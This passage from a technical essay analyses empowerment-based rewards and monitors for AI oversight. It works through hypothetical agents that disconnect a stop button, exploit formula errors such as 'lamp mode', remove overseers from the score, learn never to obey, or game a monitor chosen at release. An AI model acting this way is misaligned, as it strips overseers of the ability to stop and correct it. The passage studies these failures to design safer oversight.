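The obvious fix is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the other 48 per cent. The bystander also reached their goal more often. But the user earned significantly less reward than with the assistant that ignored the bystander.

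The user's loss is a little surprising, because the original assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. Training may have failed to find that harmless solution, or a different arrangement may have given a higher total while helping the user less. The repair still worked for the bystander, but whether the user's loss is acceptable depends on how much the designer thinks the assistant owes each of them.

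The sum would be harder to use in a crowded hospital because the assistant would need to know what every bystander could do and estimate how its actions affected each of them. The assistant would also harm one person whenever others gained more in total.

The freeze is the most worrying result for oversight, because the assistant learned to disable another person directly. The bystander had no authority over the assistant and wasn't trying to stop it, so the assistant wasn't resisting correction. But the result shows that training can teach an assistant to disable someone when the reward leaves that person out.

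In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, Ellis and colleagues, and Heitzig and Potham, nobody had an off-switch for the trained agent. None of the experiments tested whether an agent would change what people want in order to raise its score. They therefore do not test the predictions about off-switches and persuasion in earlier sections, which rest on mathematics and argument.

### One score for several overseers

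Suppose the agent has two overseers: an operator with the usual four buttons and a safety officer with a stop button that overrides them. If the officer stops the agent 10 per cent of the time, the operator's three choices other than stopping succeed only 90 per cent of the time. With $\zeta=2$, the operator's individual power is $\log_2(1+3\times0.9^2)\approx1.78$ bits. An agent rewarded only for the operator's power could raise this to 2 bits by disconnecting the officer's button.

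The officer is in the same position as Yang and colleagues' bystander. A shared queue for instructions could correspond to the hallway, because an agent that filled it with the operator's requests would delay the officer's order to stop. This could happen without any hostility, simply because the officer's interventions interfere with the operator's goals.

Heitzig and Potham combine the power of everyone affected in a way that gives the most weight to the least powerful:

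$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

Here $I_h(s)$ is each person's individual power, and $\xi$ (xi) sets how strongly the formula protects people with little power. Suppose the officer has 1 bit of power because they can choose whether to stop the agent, and the operator's power would rise from 2 bits to 4 if the agent could never be interrupted. The table uses $\xi=1$, as in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper.

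| Officer's button | Operator's power | Officer's power | Sum | Heitzig and Potham's aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 2 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.42 bits |
| Disconnected | 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits | −0.09 bits |

An agent rewarded for the sum would disconnect the button, while one rewarded for the aggregate would leave it alone no matter how much the operator stood to gain.

The protection weakens as the number of people grows. In Corollary 4.1, Heitzig and Potham show that no gains to $k$ others who start with 1 bit each can outweigh the loss of one person's last bit, provided that $k\le2^{\xi}-1$. With $\xi=1$, this covers only one other person, so an agent can justify taking the officer's last bit by raising two operators from 1 bit each to just over 2. A designer could protect the officer against gains to seven people by setting $\xi=3$, and against gains to 1,023 people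 by setting $\xi=10$, but at such high values the agent gives little weight to anyone except the least powerful.

The formula protects a person's last choice, which may not be their most important one. Suppose two overseers each have a separate four-button panel, with a different part of the agent's work under each. If the agent removes one overseer's shutdown button, that overseer still has three choices. The agent can more than make up for the loss by giving the other overseer three extra options, even if these are trivial entries on the goal list. (The calculation uses their formula with $\xi=1$ and assumes that every option works.)

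The aggregate also gives no clear answer about who should be able to stop an agent that two people share. Suppose both overseers have the usual four goals, and each assumes that the other is equally likely to want any of them. When they choose different tasks, the agent picks one of the two at random. The designer is considering two rules for shutdown:

| Rule | Chance of achieving shutdown | Chance of achieving each other goal | Individual power |
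|---|---|---|---|
| Either overseer can shut the agent down | 100% | 50% | 0.81 bits |
| Both must agree to shut it down; otherwise the agent follows the other request | 25% | 75% | 0.81 bits |

With $\zeta=2$, the two rules tie exactly, because the second makes every other goal easier to achieve. A designer who wants one worried person to be able to stop the agent has to impose that rule separately. Heitzig and Potham mention scoring what groups can achieve together as an alternative, but they leave people's power over one another for future work. (The comparison of shutdown rules applies their formula and is not in their paper.)

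Another difficulty is whom to include in the sum. Heitzig and Potham take the set of people as given, and acknowledge that deciding who counts will be a problem in large settings. Adding a person to the sum lowers the aggregate unless that person has infinite power. With $\xi=1$, two overseers who have 2 bits each give an aggregate of 1 bit, while one overseer with 2 bits gives 2. An agent that could get one of the two overseers removed from the sum would therefore raise the aggregate by 1 bit without empowering anybody.

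The designer could keep the list out of the agent's reach and still count anyone who leaves as having zero power, so that removing an overseer would lower the score. But the agent would have a reason to stop people from retiring, or to restore their access afterwards, so someone other than the agent would need to approve genuine departures.

The designer must also decide whether to count only overseers or everyone the agent affects. If only overseers count, the score doesn't protect a hospital's patients, just as it doesn't protect the bystander. Including the patients protects them but gives the agent less reason to preserve the officer's stop button. With $\xi=1$ and 1,000 patients who have 1 bit of power each, the agent could make up for taking away the officer's last bit by giving each patient about 0.0015 bits more.

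## Limiting the pressure on the score, or only monitoring it

Most of the repairs so far change the formula. A designer can also keep the formula and change how the score is used. The agent might prefer higher scores only mildly, or treat the score as a limit while it works on something else. People might also monitor the score without using it to reward the agent.

### How strongly should the agent prefer a higher score?

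Under the soft maximisation rule of Heitzig and Potham, the odds between two actions $a$ and $b$ depend only on how far apart their scores are:

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=2^{\beta\,(Q(a)-Q(b))}$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$, and $Q(a)$ is the long-term human power, in bits, that the agent expects afterwards. If one action is worth one bit more than another, the agent is twice as likely to take it at $\beta=1$ and 32 times as likely at $\beta=5$. At $\beta=0$ the agent acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always taking the action with the highest $Q(a)$.

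Heitzig and Potham want $\beta$ low enough to limit the errors of full maximisation, but high enough that the agent seldom takes actions that are disempowering by its own score. They add in their 2025 paper that some randomness lets the agent explore and improve its world model. The rule also treats distant harm consistently, because a delay lowers every action's score by the same number of bits and the odds between them stay the same.

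Neither paper explains how to find the right value. In the gridworld where the robot fetched a key, Heitzig and Potham set $\beta$ to 5 to avoid over-optimisation.

The lamp example shows that this gives little protection. An agent scored on channel capacity overrates lamp mode, in which no button works, by 5.30 bits. The table shows the rule applied to this error and, for comparison, to a real loss of 0.42 bits from permanently disconnecting the off-switch. The last column is only an illustration, because Heitzig and Potham's agent does not maximise channel capacity. But scoring by individual power produces similar errors when the goal list includes lamp settings.

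| $\beta$ | Chance of disconnecting a working off-switch, in a single choice | Odds of choosing lamp mode over button mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 43% | 39 to 1 |
| 5 | 19% | 95 million to 1 |
| 16 | 1% | about $3\times10^{25}$ to 1 |

No row in the table is acceptable. A $\beta$ low enough to limit the error's effect also leaves the agent almost indifferent to its off-switch and to useful work. At $\beta=0.1$, an action that adds one bit of real power, such as unlocking a door that doubles the space a person can reach, is only 1.07 times as likely as doing nothing.

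Lowering $\beta$ further helps only while the error is small enough. The error has no upper limit, so it can grow large enough to defeat any fixed positive $\beta$. With seven lamps and 20 moments instead of three, lamp mode leads by 53.7 bits, and even at $\beta=0.1$ the agent prefers it by 41 to 1.

The off-switch figures are also optimistic because they assume the agent chooses only once. An agent that can cut the wire at any step has a new chance to do so each time. Its long-term score also reflects the chance that it will cut the wire later, so keeping the switch today adds little to the score if the agent expects to cut it soon anyway. With $\beta=5$ and a discount of 0.99, the chance of cutting the wire is about 49 per cent per step, compared with 19 per cent for a single choice. (These calculations use Heitzig and Potham's rule with their other parameters set to 1, and are not in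 their papers.) A designer could bring the figure back to 19 per cent by having the agent choose softly among whole plans instead of single steps.

Capping the score limits the damage more directly. With a cap of 4 bits, lamp mode's lead shrinks to 0.30 bits and the odds at $\beta=5$ fall to 2.8 to 1, but the agent still prefers the wrong panel. A cap of 3.70 bits would make it indifferent between the two panels, and choosing that cap would require the designer to know how much a fully working panel should score.

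### How bad can an imperfect proxy get?

Heitzig and Potham compare their trade-off to one that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied for ordinary rewards in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In that model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the agent's reward includes only some of them, and all of them draw on the same limited resources. If the agent's optimisation converges, it leaves every omitted attribute at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if such an attribute were above its minimum, the agent could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources for an attribute that the reward includes.

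In one of their examples, a person values the sum of four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. If all four are equal, each can reach 5, for a total of 20. An agent rewarded for only two of them raises those two to about 7.1 each. If the others cannot go below zero, they fall to zero and the total drops to about 14.1. A hospital's maintenance budget could work the same way. If the score counts working buttons and distinct results, but not staff training or clear fault reports, an agent that controls the budget has a reason to cut both.

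Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, the agent can push the person's wellbeing below any level if the neglected attributes can fall far enough and no attribute can become extreme while the person stays well off.

These theorems assume that the agent eventually reaches the highest proxy score available, so they don't directly cover soft maximisation. They also assume scarcity, because an agent that can keep the staff practised without lowering its score has no reason to stop doing so. In the four-attribute example, the person's utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, which favours stopping early. But the proxy keeps rising, so a designer who watches only the proxy cannot tell when to stop.

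Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who revises the proxy at regular intervals can do better, at least in theory. That remedy suits a reward for ranking videos, but it is less reliable for a reward meant to protect the overseer's ability to make revisions, because an early error may leave the overseer unable to correct the next one.

More recent theory suggests that even a very accurate proxy may not be safe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Skalse and colleagues (2022), who defined reward hacking formally and found that essentially no pair of reward functions is immune to it. Roughly, a pair is hackable if some change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other.

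Cross and colleagues themselves ask how accurate a proxy must be to rule out disaster. In their railway example, an agent controls two switches and agrees with people about three of the four possible settings. It gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. One of the optimisers they define has the same exponential form as soft maximisation. Starting from equal chances, it picks the collision 31 per cent of the time at strength 1 and 70 per cent at strength 10. (The percentages follow from their table of values.)

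They then prove that in a continuous, bounded world, any positive error tolerance admits some catastrophic proxy. The proxy they construct matches the true values except for a spike at the worst possible state. The spike can be so narrow that tests almost never hit it, yet a strong enough optimiser always ends up there. A proxy can also include everything people care about and still be unsafe if its weights are wrong. For example, an agent that values both the number of meals a restaurant serves and its customers' satisfaction may serve as many meals as possible and ignore satisfaction. A power score that includes both shutdown and lamp colours has the same weakness.

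Cross and colleagues say they prove only that such proxies exist. They don't estimate how often training would produce one, and they call their spike not particularly natural. This caveat is fair for the theorem but less reassuring about power scores, because the lamp error follows from the most obvious way of counting what a person can influence, without anyone having to plant it.

They also suggest quantilizers, a design by Jessica Taylor (2016) in which the agent picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of actions instead of always taking the best one. If the designer measures that fraction by how often a trusted human operator would take each action, the agent is at most $1/q$ times as likely as the operator to take any particular action. For example, if the operator would choose lamp mode once in a million decisions, an agent with $q$ set to 1 per cent would choose it at most once in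 10,000.

This limit holds whether the formula overrates lamp mode by 5 bits or by 500, which is its main advantage over soft maximisation. Heitzig and Potham's rule also starts from equal chances for all actions, so lowering $\beta$ makes behaviour more random, which isn't safe in a hospital. A quantilizer moves towards the operator's behaviour instead.

But the guarantee weakens over many decisions. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions may well choose lamp mode once, which is enough if the change is permanent. A quantilizer is also no better than its operator at tasks the operator would never attempt.

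### Power as a limit instead of a goal

An agent could also help its current user with ordinary tasks while treating human power as a constraint. Besides the constraint based on the starting level, Heitzig and Potham suggest one based on today's level. It permits an action only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')}\big]\le\frac{2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}$$

where $P(s)$ is people's combined power now, $L(s')$ is long-term power after the action, $\gamma_r$ is the agent's discount factor and $\eta$ sets how much it dislikes swings in power over time. The right-hand side is the value for a future in which power stays at today's level for ever.

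The limit helps in two ways. Disconnecting the off-switch on the plain control panel would lower the overseer's power from 2 bits to 1.58, so the rule forbids it. The agent also earns nothing for power above the limit, so it has no reason to build a menu with 147 options.

But the agent now has a task that shutdown would interrupt, which brings back the motive for resisting shutdown that a pure power score was meant to remove. The agent only has to offset any loss in the score. If the goal list includes the settings of a two-colour lamp, the agent can disconnect shutdown and add the lamp, which leaves the overseer with six combinations of result and colour. These score 2.58 bits, above the original 2. An agent looking for the easiest way to satisfy the rule is still searching for errors in the formula, and it can stop as soon as it finds one large enough.

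The rule also permits gambles. Suppose an action would probably raise the overseer's power permanently from 2 bits to 3, but might reduce it permanently to zero. With the parameters set to 1, the rule allows the action as long as the chance of losing everything is no more than one in seven. The extra bit could be a lamp. (These examples are worked out from the rule and are not in the paper.)

Persuasion passes as well, since it leaves every option in place.

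Obedience can also make the constraint impossible to satisfy. If an overseer with 2 bits of power orders a permanent shutdown that will leave the overseer with only 1 bit, an agent that has to carry out the order will break the constraint.

Measuring against today's level also lets losses become permanent. If a fire leaves the overseer with 1 bit, the agent only has to preserve that 1 bit. A limit fixed at the original 2 bits would require the agent to repair the loss, even when repair is impossible.

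A designer could instead allow any action whose score comes within a set margin of the best one available. At least one action always qualifies, even in a crisis. But with a margin of half a bit, disconnecting the off-switch qualifies too, and a much smaller margin still allows a small loss at every step. The designer would therefore also need to separately forbid the agent from interfering with shutdown and require it to obey a shutdown order whatever the score.

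### Measuring without rewarding

The remaining option is to keep the score out of the agent's training and use it only to check on the overseer. Individual power is hard to use this way because it depends on what people would do if they had goals they may never have, which logs don't record. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a measure that a company could estimate from usage records.

They divide the interaction into fixed periods, with one goal pursued in each. The measure needs two figures. One is efficacy, $\bar P$, the success rate that persuasion could inflate. The other is specificity, $\bar K$, the average number of listed goals met in a period, whether anyone wanted them or not. With $N$ goals on the list, a goal picked at random is met with probability $\bar K/N$. Their satisfaction floor (Theorem 6.1) states that

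$$\mathrm{MI}(G;\xi)\ge d\!\left(\bar P\,\Big\|\,\frac{\bar K}{N}\right)$$

The left-hand side is goal revelation, from the crossed-wires example, and the right-hand side is the comparison with chance from the discussion of baselines.

The proof discards everything about a period except whether it met the pursued goal. In the real records, a period meets its goal with probability $\bar P$. If the records were shuffled so that each goal was paired with the events of a random period, this probability would be $\bar K/N$. Goal revelation measures how far the real records differ from the shuffled ones, and discarding information cannot increase that difference.

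The table applies the floor to the four-button panel, where each period meets exactly one goal.

| How the panel behaves | Pursued goal met | Satisfaction floor |
|---|---|---|
| Always does what the overseer wants | 100% | 2 bits |
| Works 61% of the time and otherwise does something else | 61% | 0.42 bits |
| Ignores the overseer and picks at random | 25% | 0 bits |
| Never does what the overseer wants | 0% | 0.42 bits |

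A panel that never obeys gets the same value as one that obeys 61 per cent of the time, because consistent disobedience is also informative. Anyone using the measure therefore also has to check that the success rate is above chance.

The satisfaction floor handles one kind of padding better than individual power does. Padding the panel's four goals with 96 conditions that always hold raises individual power from 2 bits to 6.64, but lowers the satisfaction floor from 2 bits to about 0.04. The floor falls because a goal picked at random is now met 97 per cent of the time, so success proves very little.

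It is less useful for rarely used controls. The theorem assumes that people pursue every listed goal equally often, but the overseer in the earlier example presses "continue" 97 per cent of the time. If that overseer's shutdown button is broken, the overall success rate is still 99 per cent. An analyst could calculate a success rate for each goal and give each rate equal weight, but 1,000 periods would include only about ten attempted shutdowns. Even if all ten worked, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Regular drills would supply more data.

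Someone also has to record which goal the overseer was pursuing and whether it was met. If the agent writes those records, the measure is reliable only if the agent reports honestly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise warn that the estimate is only as good as its labels and depends on the goal list and on where each period begins and ends.

They use the floor only for monitoring because rewarding a system for its score on a measure corrupts the measure. In the panel, an agent whose success rate is 20 per cent, just below chance, scores 0.01 bits. Its score falls if it obeys slightly more often and rises if it obeys less often, reaching 0.42 bits if it never obeys. An agent that learns by small improvements could therefore learn never to obey, although perfect obedience would score 2 bits.

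### Checking one measure against another

A designer may be able to catch some errors by monitoring several measures at once, because the measures are related. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that individual power guarantees a certain minimum of goal revelation, and that goal revelation can never exceed channel capacity. The guarantee assumes that the goals do not overlap and are equally likely.

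A low capacity is therefore a reliable warning sign. If a four-goal panel has a capacity of only 0.5 bits, their inequality limits the overseer's average success rate to about 65 per cent, however skilled the overseer is. But a high capacity doesn't guarantee a high success rate, as we saw with the lamps.

To see how often the measures agree in ordinary cases, the researchers used their thousand random environments, which have 50 states each. In each state, a person chooses among eight actions that lead by chance to one of five outcomes. For each environment, they checked which state each measure ranked highest.

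| Measures compared | Same best state |
|---|---|
| Channel capacity and goal revelation | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and the minimum guaranteed by individual power | 41.8% |

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare these rates to a coin flip. That slightly understates the agreement, since two unrelated rankings of 50 states would have the same top state only 2 per cent of the time. Near misses were also common. On average, the state with the highest guaranteed minimum ranked above 96 per cent of the others for goal revelation. So in random environments, choosing by one measure usually gives a good result on the next.

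That agreement would be weaker in the settings that matter for oversight. The rankings diverged as the researchers added outcomes and actions, and a real workplace has far more than five outcomes. The simulation also left out the two known causes of severe disagreement, trivial options and crossed wires. The researchers note that adding either can reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. An agent with a reason to game one measure would look for such cases.

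Keeping a measure out of the reward doesn't remove all pressure on it either, because developers act on its readings. Suppose that 1 per cent of trained agents happen to game the monitor, and that doing so always gives the highest reading. A company that trains 100 agents and releases the one with the highest reading has a 63 per cent chance of releasing one that games the monitor. If it instead rejects the lowest-scoring half and picks at random from the rest, the chance is about 2 per cent.
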